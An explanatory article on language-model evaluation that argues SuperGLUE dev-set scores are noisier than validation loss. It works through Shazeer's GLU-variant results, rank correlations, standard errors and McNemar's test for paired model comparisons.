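# Why SuperGLUE accuracy is a noisier measure of language-model quality than validation loss

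## How language models are scored: validation loss and SuperGLUE

A language model is a program that estimates how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example of an unfinished sentence about the water of Walden Pond. After "so beautifully", the next word is probably "blue" or "clear" and almost certainly not "refrigerator".

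Researchers commonly compare language models in two ways. They can measure validation loss, which shows how well each model predicts text it has never seen, or they can give every model the same set of small language-understanding tests and compare the scores. The best-known set is SuperGLUE, which dates from 2019. When several models are similar, the one with the lowest validation loss often isn't the one with the highest test scores, and the tests within SuperGLUE also give conflicting results.

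### Predicting held-out text

Most of a model's training is pretraining. A program called a tokenizer splits a very large body of text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. The training program runs the tokens through the model, compares the model's predictions with the tokens that actually came next, and adjusts the model's parameters (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output) to make those tokens more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answers are already in it. Models that predict the next token, such as GPT-2, are called decoders. Encoders, such as Google's BERT, instead predict tokens that the training program has hidden within a passage.

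A model can predict its own training text well simply by having memorised parts of it. So before pretraining starts, researchers set some text aside and never train on it. Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts*, kept back 5% of the documents in a corpus of 18.5 billion tokens, which comes to something like 900 million tokens if those documents are of average length. The validation loss is the model's average error on this held-out text:

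L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(token | context)

N is the number of tokens in the held-out text, and p is the probability the model assigned to the actual token given its context. The unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. Each token contributes −ln p, called its surprisal, so a lower loss is better. A token assigned a probability of 1 adds 0, one assigned 0.5 adds 0.69, and one assigned 0.01 adds 4.61.

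If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.02, their surprisals are 0.69, 1.39, 2.30 and 3.91 nats. The loss L is the average of these, 2.07 nats per token. Many papers instead report the perplexity, e^L, which is about 8 here. This means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

A difference in loss of only 0.05 nats corresponds to a difference of about 5% in perplexity at any level of loss, since e^0.05 is 1.051. For example, models with losses of 3.00 and 2.95 have perplexities of 20.1 and 19.1.

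Validation losses can only be compared between models that predict the same held-out text, split into the same tokens. Peña and Herbold trained encoders and decoders with different tokenizers and decided that the losses were not comparable across their experiments. They used the loss curves only to check that training was going as it should, and ranked the models by task scores.

### Fine-tuning and the eight tasks

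A freshly pretrained model continues text or fills gaps in it. To get it to answer questions with "yes" or "no", researchers usually fine-tune it, which means giving it a second, much shorter round of training on labelled examples of the task. For the baselines in *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) made a separate copy of the pretrained BERT for each task. They put a small classifier on top of each copy and trained the copy for at most ten passes through that task's examples. This turned one pretrained model into eight fine-tuned ones, each with its own score.

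Wang and colleagues built SuperGLUE because its predecessor, GLUE, left little room to measure further progress. By July 2019 the best system scored 88.4 on GLUE, above the estimated human score of 87.1. They called for proposals, received about 30, and dropped the tasks that were too hard for people without extensive training or too easy for a BERT baseline, which left eight tasks.

| Task | What the model must do | Metric | Train | Dev |
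|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question about a short passage | Accuracy | 9,427 | 3,270 |
| CB (CommitmentBank) | Judge whether a text implies a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open | Mean of accuracy and F1 | 250 | 56 |
| COPA | Pick the more plausible cause or effect of a sentence from two options | Accuracy | 400 | 100 |
| MultiRC | Mark each candidate answer to a question about a paragraph as true or false | Mean of F1 and exact match | 5,100 | 953 |
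| ReCoRD | Fill a blank in a statement about a news article with a name from the article | Mean of F1 and exact match | 100,730 | 10,000 |
| RTE | Decide whether one text implies another | Accuracy | 2,490 | 277 |
| WiC | Decide whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | Accuracy | 5,428 | 638 |
| WSC | Decide whether a pronoun refers to a given noun phrase | Accuracy | 554 | 104 |

Accuracy is the share of questions that the model gets right. F1 combines precision (the share of answers the model marked true that are true) and recall (the share of true answers that it marked true), and is low if either is low. On MultiRC, where a question can have several correct answers, exact match gives the model credit for a question only if it judges every candidate answer correctly.

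Except for MultiRC, the sizes are those of the files distributed by Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and models. Its MultiRC files have one row per candidate answer, with 27,243 rows for training and 4,848 in the dev set. The MultiRC sizes of 5,100 and 953 come from Wang and colleagues and must be counts of questions, which works out to about five candidate answers per question.

"Dev" refers to the dev set, the labelled questions on which researchers score their models during development. Each task also has a test set, but the organisers keep its answers private and limit each user to two submissions a day and six a month. This makes it harder to tune a system to the test set, but it also means that researchers comparing twenty variants of a model have to use the dev sets.

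The SuperGLUE score is the plain mean of eight task scores. Where a task has two metrics, Wang and colleagues average them first. Their strongest baseline, a BERT with extra training on related datasets, scored 79.0 on BoolQ, 87.6 on CB, 73.8 on COPA, 47.1 on MultiRC, 71.7 on ReCoRD, 79.0 on RTE, 69.5 on WiC and 64.3 on WSC, for a mean of 71.5. The bottom of the scale is in effect 47.1, the score of a program that always gives the most common answer. On WSC, that program scores 65.1, higher than the BERT baseline's 64.3.

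Wang and colleagues weighted every task equally because they had no fair criterion for weighting them differently. CB, COPA, WSC and RTE together make up half of the suite average but only 537 of the roughly 15,400 dev questions, or 3.5%. One more correct answer on CB raises its accuracy by 1.8 points, while the same gain on BoolQ takes 58 more correct answers. On tasks as small as these four, the chance selection of questions can shift the score by several points. Weighting by size would not obviously be better, since ReCoRD alone would then make up about two thirds of the score.

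### The usual experiment

Much pretraining research follows the same outline. A team pretrains one model with a change, such as a new mix of training text or a modified architecture, and one without it. The team then fine-tunes both models on the tasks, compares their suite averages, and recommends the recipe of the model with the higher average.

A recent study by Peña and Herbold tested whether models that work with the text around software, such as bug reports and developer discussions, gain from pretraining on such text. They continued pretraining 16 existing models, ranging from 108 million to 7.2 billion parameters, on their new corpus, and for most of them also trained a new model of the same design from scratch. They then fine-tuned all the models on 20 software tasks and on seven of the SuperGLUE tasks, all but ReCoRD.

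The original 16 models had SuperGLUE averages between 56.9% and 71.9%. Continued pretraining on 3.3 billion tokens changed them by between −5.6 and +7.1 points, with a mean change of 0.0. Peña and Herbold also tested whether each change was consistent across the seven tasks, and counted a comparison as decisive only if one outcome reached a probability of 95%. Over two training budgets, seven of the 32 SuperGLUE comparisons between an original model and its continued version were decisive. When the new models were trained from scratch, most comparisons were decisive, and all of the decisive ones found the new model worse. The method therefore detects large differences well enough, but it left most of the small ones undecided, and those are what most teams want to know about.

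Every step of such an experiment contains random choices, including the initial weights of a new model, the order in which it reads the data, and the starting values of the small classifier used in fine-tuning. A number called the seed fixes these choices, so the same recipe with another seed gives a somewhat different model and score. Peña and Herbold used one seed, 42, throughout, as did *ModernELECTRA* (2026), a comparison of small encoders on GLUE. One of the models in *ModernELECTRA* scores 85.1, against 84.7 for a rival more than twice its size. That comparison uses single runs, training settings chosen on development data, and a rival's score copied from an earlier paper, all common practices.

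### Two meanings of "better"

When a paper calls one model better than another, "better" may refer to predicting text or to doing tasks. People often treat these abilities as the same, and there is reason to expect them to go together, since predicting the next word well often depends on following the passage.

But predicting text well does not always depend on understanding it. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a passage in which somebody moves a key from a drawer to a box. A model that has only learned that keys and drawers go together will predict a lot of ordinary sentences well, but it will still be wrong about where the key is now. Its loss can therefore fall without the model gaining the ability that a comprehension question tests.

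In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) pretrained models of four sizes, from 20 million to 750 million parameters, each on the same 10 billion tokens of books. They varied only the context window, the length of text that the model sees at once during training, and tried seven windows from 512 to 32,768 tokens. The best window was around 8,192 tokens when judged by loss on a collection of language-modelling texts, but around 2,048 when judged by SuperGLUE accuracy. They suspect that the length of the test questions is part of the reason, in which case the disagreement would reflect SuperGLUE itself as much as the models.

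Researchers have also used SuperGLUE without any fine-tuning. In this zero-shot setting, the pretrained model computes a probability for the text of each possible answer, the probabilities are adjusted for answer length, and the most probable answer counts as the model's choice. This method takes less compute and removes one source of randomness, but it measures something slightly different. *UltraBERT* (2026) illustrates the difference with a 1.3-billion-parameter encoder. When the encoder had only five worked examples in its input, it kept improving on multiple-choice questions as pretraining went on. When it was also trained further on the multiple-choice format, its accuracy levelled off, and more pretraining did not help. Whether the extra pretraining improved the model therefore depends on which score is used.

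### SuperGLUE today

SuperGLUE no longer separates the strongest systems well. Wang and colleagues estimated human performance at 89.8, nearly 20 points above their best baseline, and expected the gap to be hard to close, but it closed in about a year and a half. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that its DeBERTa model had reached 89.9, or 90.3 for several copies combined, and VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance* noted that a Google system had also passed the human baseline. *Toward Efficient Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation via Self-Evolution* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2022) described a system that took first place with 91.3 in October 2022. At that point seven systems scored above the human baseline, all within one point of each other.

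After that, submissions to the leaderboard largely stopped. According to CodeSOTA's *GLUE & SuperGLUE*, a third-party tracker, none of the GPT-4, GPT-5, Claude, Gemini or Llama models has an official entry. Developers of frontier models have since stopped reporting scores on some later tests too. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) finds no reported score for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which several models had already scored above 90.

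SuperGLUE tasks are still hard for small research models. Peña and Herbold's models mostly scored in the high fifties and sixties, and about a fifth of their fine-tuned SuperGLUE models had ill-defined confusion matrices, which typically happens when a model never gives one of the possible answers. Suites of this kind also remain part of BabyLM, a yearly competition in which teams pretrain models on 10 million or 100 million words of English. Much of its evaluation is zero-shot, but one of the nine scores in 2026 is an average over seven fine-tuning tasks (*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). Those tasks are BoolQ, MultiRC, RTE and WSC from SuperGLUE, plus three from GLUE (Meyer, *Subword Segmental BabyLMs*, 2026). Yang and colleagues, who entered the competition with an autonomous AI research system, warn that such scores are comparable only if the fine-tuning seeds, classifiers,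 training settings and method of model selection stay the same.

The margins between models on SuperGLUE are narrow. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) compares a new small model with two official baselines on the seven-task average, and the three models score 62.55, 63.80 and 65.13. On the overall leaderboard, which averages all nine scores, Yang and colleagues found neighbouring entries only 0.01 points apart.

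## Eight versions of one model, ranked by loss and by task

The disagreement between loss and task scores is easiest to see among nearly equal models. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) reports the validation loss and every SuperGLUE task score for eight versions of a Google language model that differ in one component. All eight have the same number of parameters and need the same amount of computation, so any difference in their results comes from that component or from chance.

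### The component that changed

The models are Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. A Transformer is a stack of layers, and each layer does two things to the list of numbers (the vector) that represents a token. An attention step mixes in information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward network transforms each token's vector on its own. The standard feed-forward network multiplies the vector x by a matrix W₁, sets every negative number in the result to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix W₂:

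FFN(x) = max(xW₁, 0) W₂

Two of Shazeer's versions replace ReLU, the operation that removes the negative numbers, with a smoother function. GELU multiplies each number z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Swish multiplies it by the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which rises gradually from 0 to 1.

The other five versions use a gate. The network computes two products, xW and xV, puts the first through a function, and multiplies the two results entry by entry (⊗):

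FFN(x) = (σ(xW) ⊗ xV) W₂

The first product then controls how much of each entry of the second gets through. The version with the sigmoid is GLU. ReGLU, GEGLU and SwiGLU replace the sigmoid with ReLU, GELU and Swish respectively, and Bilinear uses no function.

A gated network has three matrices instead of two, so Shazeer cut its inner width by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048. The token vectors have 768 entries, so the plain network has 2 × 768 × 3,072 parameters and the gated one has 3 × 768 × 2,048, which are both 4,718,592.

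Shazeer had no theory of why gates should help, and wrote that "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence", so the only evidence for them is the measurements.

### Training and scoring

Everything else closely followed T5, an earlier Google model with a 12-layer encoder that reads the input and a 12-layer decoder that writes the output. Shazeer pretrained each version once, for 524,288 steps, on C4, a large collection of cleaned web pages. The model had to fill in short stretches that had been cut out of the text. Shazeer measured validation loss on the same exercise with held-out C4 text. He called it log-perplexity and considered it "a good indicator of model quality".

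Shazeer then fine-tuned each pretrained model once, for 131,072 steps, on a mixture of SuperGLUE, GLUE and the question-answering dataset SQuAD. For each task, he reported the best dev-set score from any checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) during fine-tuning. He described the results as noisy.

Shazeer trained each version in full only once, so the experiment has no repeated measurement of any final loss or task score. He estimated the noise in two other ways. For the loss, he trained four models of each version for 65,536 steps, an eighth of the full length, and reported the standard deviation of the four. For the tasks, he used the standard deviations that T5's developers had obtained by training their own baseline ten times from scratch with different seeds. These were 0.42 points for the SuperGLUE average, 0.37 for BoolQ and 3.2 for the F1 score on CB.

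### The scores

The rows below run from the lowest loss to the highest, with the best value in each column in bold. Where a task has two metrics, the score is their mean. T5's developers gave a standard deviation for each metric separately, so the table shows the mean of the two standard deviations. This equals the score's standard deviation if the metrics rise and fall together and is slightly too high otherwise. The standard deviation for the loss is the median over the eight versions.

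| Version | Loss | Suite average | BoolQ | CB | COPA | MultiRC | ReCoRD | RTE | WiC | WSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEGLU | **1.633** | 73.96 | 81.19 | 84.80 | 72.00 | **59.23** | 74.94 | 83.39 | 67.08 | 83.65 |
| SwiGLU | 1.636 | **74.56** | 81.19 | 85.84 | 73.00 | 57.14 | **74.95** | **85.20** | 67.24 | 86.54 |
| ReGLU | 1.645 | 73.66 | 80.89 | **88.72** | 67.00 | 57.91 | 74.63 | 84.48 | 67.40 | 79.81 |
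| Bilinear | 1.648 | 73.81 | **81.53** | 85.89 | **76.00** | 58.48 | 74.54 | 82.67 | **69.28** | 78.85 |
| GLU | 1.663 | 73.95 | 80.95 | 80.60 | 73.00 | 57.55 | 73.86 | 84.12 | 67.71 | **87.50** |
| ReLU | 1.677 | 72.76 | 80.15 | 86.33 | 70.00 | 58.04 | 73.32 | 83.39 | 67.71 | 77.88 |
| GELU | 1.679 | 72.98 | 80.64 | 88.66 | 74.00 | 57.27 | 72.50 | 81.59 | 68.34 | 75.96 |
| Swish | 1.683 | 72.40 | 80.43 | 80.84 | 67.00 | 57.74 | 72.85 | 81.95 | 68.18 | 81.73 |
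| Range | 0.050 | 2.16 | 1.38 | 8.13 | 9.00 | 2.09 | 2.46 | 3.61 | 2.20 | 11.54 |
| Standard deviation | 0.005 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 2.90 | 2.74 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 1.23 | 0.85 | 2.03 |
| Range ÷ standard deviation | 10 | 5.2 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 6.6 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 5.7 |
| Rank correlation with loss | | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.95 | 0.68 | −0.73 | 0.45 |

GEGLU has the lowest loss but scores highest on only one of the eight tasks, MultiRC. Bilinear, fourth by loss, scores highest on BoolQ, COPA and WiC. SwiGLU leads on ReCoRD and RTE, ReGLU on CB, and GLU on WSC. Some margins are tiny. SwiGLU beats GEGLU on ReCoRD by 0.01 points, and GEGLU is ahead on exact match, one of that task's two metrics. Even if all eight versions were equally good, chance would spread the top scores over several of them, so the number of versions with a top score proves little by itself.

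Among the other tests in the fine-tuning mixture, ReGLU has the highest GLUE average, 84.67, and Bilinear has the highest exact-match score on SQuAD, 83.82. A researcher could therefore have recommended GEGLU based on loss, SwiGLU based on SuperGLUE, ReGLU on GLUE, or Bilinear on SQuAD.

The suite averages that Shazeer reports are 1.4 to 2.1 points below the mean of the eight task scores beside them in the table. This is probably because each average comes from a single checkpoint, while each task score comes from whichever checkpoint did best on that task. Ranking the models by the mean of their task scores instead moves Bilinear from fourth place to second and GEGLU from second to third.

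It also affects the comparison with T5, whose published average of 71.36 equals the mean of its task scores. Shazeer's ReLU model has the same architecture as T5 and appears to beat it by 1.4 points, but the lead is 3.2 points when both averages are calculated as the mean of the task scores. Shazeer attributed T5's lower scores to pretraining with dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network.

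### Which differences are larger than chance

Eight runs of one unchanged model would also give eight different scores. Minitab's *Unbiasing constants d2(), d3(), and d4()*, a reference table for quality control, puts the average range of eight draws from a normal distribution at 2.85 standard deviations. The range has a standard deviation of 0.82, so a range of 3.5 would not be unusual. According to a University of Washington table of critical values, chance produces a range above 4.29 standard deviations only 5% of the time if the standard deviation is known exactly. That threshold is 5.43 if the standard deviation is estimated from ten runs, as T5's figures are.

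The range of the loss is 10 standard deviations, or 9 if the eight estimates are pooled, far more than chance would produce. Six of the eight tasks have ranges below even the lower limit of 4.29. The ranges for CB, MultiRC, RTE and WiC are between 2.4 and 2.9 standard deviations, about what eight copies of the same model would give. On CB, for example, the eight versions get between 47 and 51 of the 56 answers right. The ranges for COPA and BoolQ are somewhat wider, at 3.3 and 3.8. Only ReCoRD and WSC are above the higher limit of 5.43.

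The suite average, at 5.2, falls between the two limits. Its range is probably not all noise, but ten baseline runs are too few to be sure.

Both noise estimates come from conditions that differ from the full runs. The loss estimate comes from short runs, and the spread could be different after eight times as much training. The spread would have to be more than three times larger, about 0.018, for chance alone to typically produce a range of 0.05, which seems unlikely. *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) reports five complete runs, differing only in their initial weights, of a very small model with 5.5 million parameters. These runs had a perplexity of 13.85 with a standard deviation of 0.046, which corresponds to about 0.003 nats of loss.

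The task figures are less certain. T5's developers pretrained with dropout, fine-tuned for twice as many steps as Shazeer did and used different mixtures of tasks. Their baseline scored 25.8 on MultiRC's exact match, while Shazeer's ReLU model scored 39.1, and the spread of scores may not be the same at different levels of performance. The WSC result is especially uncertain, because a standard deviation of 2.2 instead of 2.0 would bring its range back under the limit.

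The range of 0.05 nats is only 3% of the loss, but developers of larger models care about even smaller gaps. *Training nGPT* (2026) compares SwiGLU with squared ReLU, another plain function, in models of up to 30 billion parameters. SwiGLU's training loss was up to 1% lower, and the paper estimates that a gap of this size could be equivalent to 20–25% faster pretraining.

### How far the tasks agree with the loss

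A rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are. It is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For n models, with d the difference between a model's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

GEGLU is first by loss and second by suite average, so its rank difference d is 1. ReGLU is third and fifth, so its d is 2. The squared differences of all eight versions add up to 12, which gives ρ = 1 − 72/504 = 0.86. For random orderings of eight items, ρ is at least 0.74 in absolute value about one time in twenty.

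The agreement is much weaker for most single tasks. ReCoRD ranks the versions almost exactly as the loss does, with a correlation of 0.95, and BoolQ follows at 0.73. These two tasks have the largest dev sets and so the smallest sampling error, the error from testing on a finite set of questions. COPA (0.10) and CB (0.02) have almost no correlation with the loss. On WiC the correlation is −0.73, so versions with lower loss tended to score worse. This is more likely to be chance than real harm from gating, since the best version answered only 14 more of the 638 questions correctly than the worst.

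Even the 0.86 for the suite average comes largely from the difference between gated and plain versions. All five gated versions have a lower loss and a higher suite average than the three plain ones. If the eight were equally good, the gated versions would take the top five places by suite average only once in 56 times. That is fairly strong evidence that gates help, and ReCoRD and BoolQ separate the two groups in the same way. Little of the correlation remains within the groups. Among the five gated versions, the rank correlation between loss and suite average is 0.5, which is weak evidence with only five models.

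Validation loss and the suite average rank GLU and ReGLU differently. ReGLU's loss is lower by 0.018 nats, more than three standard deviations, but GLU has the higher suite average, 73.95 to 73.66. The two are within 0.8 points of each other on BoolQ, MultiRC, ReCoRD, RTE and WiC. GLU is ahead by 6 points on COPA (six questions) and 7.7 on WSC (eight questions). ReGLU is ahead by 8.1 on CB, where it answered four more questions correctly. Which model has the higher average therefore depends on fewer than twenty answers.

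The same three tasks, CB, COPA and WSC, contribute about 86% of the variance of the suite average across T5's repeated runs, if errors on different tasks are independent. T5's developers warned that the noise in CB and COPA makes models harder to compare by SuperGLUE score alone.

Shazeer's results happen to include two RTE scores for each model, because SuperGLUE took the task over from GLUE. Both scores come from the same fine-tuning run and the same 277 dev questions, but T5's code words the input differently in the two versions, and the best checkpoint may differ too. GEGLU answered 231 questions correctly in the SuperGLUE version, tying for fourth place, and 220 in the GLUE version, where it came last. That difference of 11 questions is larger than the ten-question range across all eight models on SuperGLUE's RTE. SwiGLU came first in one version and GLU in the other, and the rank correlation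 between the two sets of scores is only 0.47.

### GELU against ReLU, three times

GELU and ReLU are adjacent in the table and nearly equal on both measures, with losses 0.002 nats apart and suite averages 0.2 points apart. Their scores on individual tasks differ by much more. GELU is ahead by 4.0 points on COPA and 2.3 on CB, and behind by 1.9 on WSC and 1.8 on RTE.

Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) compared GELU and ReLU twice in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, which retested dozens of published changes to the Transformer in a setup based on T5. In the main experiment, where the models track word order through the distances between tokens, both versions had a loss of 1.838, but GELU scored 75.79 on SuperGLUE and ReLU 71.66. In another experiment, where the models learned a vector for each position in the text, GELU had a loss of 1.863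 and a SuperGLUE score of 70.36, and ReLU had 1.865 and 69.72.

The losses differed by at most 0.002 in all three comparisons, while GELU led on SuperGLUE by 0.2, 4.1 and 0.6 points. Absolute losses can't be compared between Shazeer's work and that of Narang and colleagues because the setups differ, but the gap between two models within one experiment can be.

On T5's figures, GELU's lead of 4.1 points should not happen by chance. If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.42, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 0.59 (0.42 × √2), and 4.1 is seven times that. But the ReLU baseline in the main experiment may have scored unusually low. The other experiment includes a row for "relative attention with shared bias", which by its description is the same baseline. Its loss was 1.840, almost the same as in the main experiment, but its SuperGLUE score was 74.14, which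 is 2.5 points higher. Measured against that run, GELU's lead shrinks to 1.7 points.

Two runs of one recipe differ by 2.5 points, four times the gap expected from T5's standard deviation. Either the two rows differ in some way the paper does not describe, or SuperGLUE averages vary more between runs in this setup than they did across T5's ten runs. If they do vary more, and Shazeer's setup resembles this one, the differences between his suite averages mean even less than the ratio of 5.2 implies.

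*IGLU* (2026), a later comparison, measured only the loss. It trained GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer decoder, on Wikipedia text and found a test loss of 2.755 with ReLU and 2.761 with GELU.

Validation loss has a weakness too, because the result depends on when it is measured. In the short runs, GELU had a lower loss than ReLU by 0.014 nats in Shazeer's experiment (roughly three standard deviations) and by 0.025 nats in the learned-position experiment (roughly five). Both leads had disappeared by the end of pretraining. GELU apparently helps only early in training, so a researcher who stopped at an eighth of the full length would have chosen it for an advantage that does not last.

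### Repeating the whole ranking

Narang and colleagues trained all eight of Shazeer's versions in both of their experiments, so we can check how well the rankings by loss and by SuperGLUE average repeat across the three experiments. The rankings by loss have pairwise correlations of 0.91, 0.95 and 0.98. In all three experiments, the five gated versions rank ahead of the three plain ones, with GLU last among the gated. The rankings by SuperGLUE average have correlations of 0.60, 0.64 and 0.83. On that measure, ReGLU ranks fifth in Shazeer's experiment, first in the main experiment of Narang and colleagues, and fourth in their other one.

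The loss could give the same ranking every time and still measure something other than what a user of the model wants. These three experiments give little sign of that. The loss separates gated from plain networks more clearly than it separates any others, and the suite averages show the same difference when noise doesn't hide it. In the main experiment of Narang and colleagues, GELU scored above two of the gated versions on SuperGLUE, but in the other two experiments, every gated version scored above every plain one.

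SwiGLU and GEGLU are too close to rank even by loss. GEGLU was ahead by 0.003 nats in Shazeer's experiment, and SwiGLU was ahead by 0.003 and 0.001 in the two later ones, all within the run-to-run spread. The gap between their SuperGLUE averages varied much more. SwiGLU led by 0.6 points in Shazeer's experiment and by 0.04 in the second, then trailed by 1.5 in the third.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, using models of 1.2 billion parameters, about five times the size of Shazeer's. They trained their baseline, which uses SwiGLU, with three seeds to measure how much its results vary. One GEGLU run averaged 48.34% across twelve tasks, compared with a mean of 48.29% for the baseline, a gap of about a fifth of a standard deviation.

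## Error from small test sets

T5's noise figures come from ten training runs evaluated on the same dev questions, so they do not include sampling error. Small dev sets increase both sampling error and variation between runs. The T5 paper, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel et al., 2019), suggests that CB's F1 may have varied so much from run to run partly because its dev set has 56 examples.

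### The standard error of an accuracy

Suppose the n questions of a task are a random draw from a very large pool of similar questions, and the model would answer a share p of the whole pool correctly. Each question then scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its average score is p. Its variance, the average squared distance from p, is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Variances of independent questions add up, so the number of correct answers has variance np(1 − p). Dividing that number by n to get an accuracy divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the accuracy on n questions and the true p:

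SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The model's true accuracy, p, is unknown, so researchers use the measured accuracy to estimate the standard error. A model that answers 50 of CB's 56 questions correctly has a measured accuracy of 89.3% and a standard error of √(0.893 × 0.107/56) = 0.041, or 4.1 points. About 95% of measured accuracies fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy, so this model's true accuracy could be anywhere from 81% to 97%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

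*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a statistical guide from the AI company Anthropic, uses this hypothetical pool to separate the skill that a test is meant to measure from the particular questions in the test. Someone who cared only about those 56 CB texts could ignore sampling error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Sida Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving test with published questions, but nobody uses SuperGLUE that way.

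The table applies the formula to all eight tasks. The accuracies are the averages of Shazeer's eight versions, except that CB uses the 50 correct answers above and MultiRC uses the exact-match score of his ReLU model.

| Task | Dev questions | Value of one question (points) | Accuracy (%) | Standard error (points) | Share of the suite average's variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB | 56 | 1.79 | 89.3 | 4.1 | 27% |
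| COPA | 100 | 1.00 | 71.5 | 4.5 | 32% |
| WSC | 104 | 0.96 | 81.5 | 3.8 | 23% |
| RTE | 277 | 0.36 | 83.3 | 2.2 | 8% |
| WiC | 638 | 0.16 | 67.9 | 1.8 | 5% |
| MultiRC | 953 | 0.10 | 39.1 | 1.6 | 4% |
| BoolQ | 3,270 | 0.03 | 80.9 | 0.7 | 1% |
| ReCoRD | 10,000 | 0.01 | 73.9 | 0.4 | 0.3% |

The CB figure is probably too low. Half of the CB score is an F1 averaged over three classes, and the "neutral" class has so few examples that one or two answers can change that average a lot.

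Another reason the MultiRC standard error is too low is that the formula assumes independent questions. According to Wang and colleagues, the dev set draws on only 83 paragraphs, with about 11 questions each, and a model that misreads a paragraph is likely to miss several of its questions. Miller computed standard errors that allow for such clusters on two other reading tests. On DROP, with about 16 questions per passage, the standard error tripled from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On RACE-H, with about three, it grew by only 10%. If the increase for MultiRC lies between these two, its standard error is between 1.7 and 4.8 points.

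Small samples also make the human baselines noisy. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) reports that the human score on BoolQ comes from 100 test questions, about 3% of the test set. That score is 89.0, with a standard error of 3.1 points. The best of the five leading systems the paper lists scored 92.4. Its lead of 3.4 points is barely more than one standard error, so the comparison can't show whether the system beats people.

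### The error in the suite average

If the errors on different tasks are independent, the standard error of the suite average is

SE(suite) = (1/8) √(SE₁² + SE₂² + … + SE₈²)

With the figures in the table, the error comes to 1.0 point. CB, COPA and WSC contribute 82% of the variance. If those three scores were exact, the error would fall to 0.4 points. Clustering in MultiRC could raise the error to about 1.15 points at most, so it matters much less than the small size of those three test sets.

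The hidden test sets give less noisy scores. CB has 250 test questions and COPA has 500, and at the same accuracies the standard error of a suite average would be about 0.6 points. On the dev sets, a 95% interval around one suite average is about four points wide, while Shazeer's eight averages span only 2.2 points.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

That calculation overstates the error when comparing models, because the eight versions answered the same questions. If the dev set happens to contain easy questions, every version scores higher, and the gap between two versions changes less than either score. A paired comparison accounts for this by using the difference between two versions on each question.

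For models A and B, the variance of the difference on a question is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance measures how much the two models tend to get the same questions right. A paired comparison subtracts twice the covariance from the sum of the two variances, so the more the models agree, the smaller the variance of the difference between their accuracies. An unpaired comparison leaves out the covariance and only adds the two variances.

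Suppose model A answers 76 of 100 questions correctly and model B answers 70. If we know only the two scores, their standard errors are 4.3 and 4.6 points, and the standard error of the difference is √(4.3² + 4.6²) = 6.3 points. A's 6-point lead is less than one standard error of the difference.

Now suppose we also have the answers to each question:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 68 | 8 |
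| A wrong | 2 | 22 |

Both models are right or both are wrong on 90 questions, so only the 10 questions on which they disagree contribute to the difference. The variance per question is the share of disagreements minus the square of the gap, 0.10 − 0.06² = 0.0964. The standard error of the difference is therefore √(0.0964/100) = 0.031, or 3.1 points. Pairing halves the standard error, and the lead is now 1.9 standard errors.

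The usual test here is McNemar's, which Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe as standard for comparing two classifiers on the same data. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, as likely to favour B as A. With b questions that only A gets right and c that only B gets right, the test computes

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

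Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and here the value is (8 − 2)²/10 = 3.6. With so few disagreements, it is safer to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. Ten tosses split 8 to 2 or more unevenly, in either direction, 11% of the time. A's six-point lead is therefore not good evidence that A is better.

The same two scores can go with very different numbers of disagreements:

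| Only A right | Only B right | Standard error of the difference (points) | χ² | Exact probability under chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 2.4 | 6.0 | 3% |
| 8 | 2 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 11% |
| 18 | 12 | 5.4 | 1.2 | 36% |

If the models' answers were unrelated, they would disagree on about 40 questions and pairing would gain nothing.

The first row also shows the smallest gap the test can detect. Six disagreements that all favour one model have a probability of 3% under chance, and five have 6%, so a gap of fewer than six questions can never be significant at the 5% level in the exact test. Six questions equal 0.2 points on BoolQ, 6 on COPA and 10.7 on CB. Shazeer's versions were at most four CB questions apart, so no pair of them could have differed significantly on that task.

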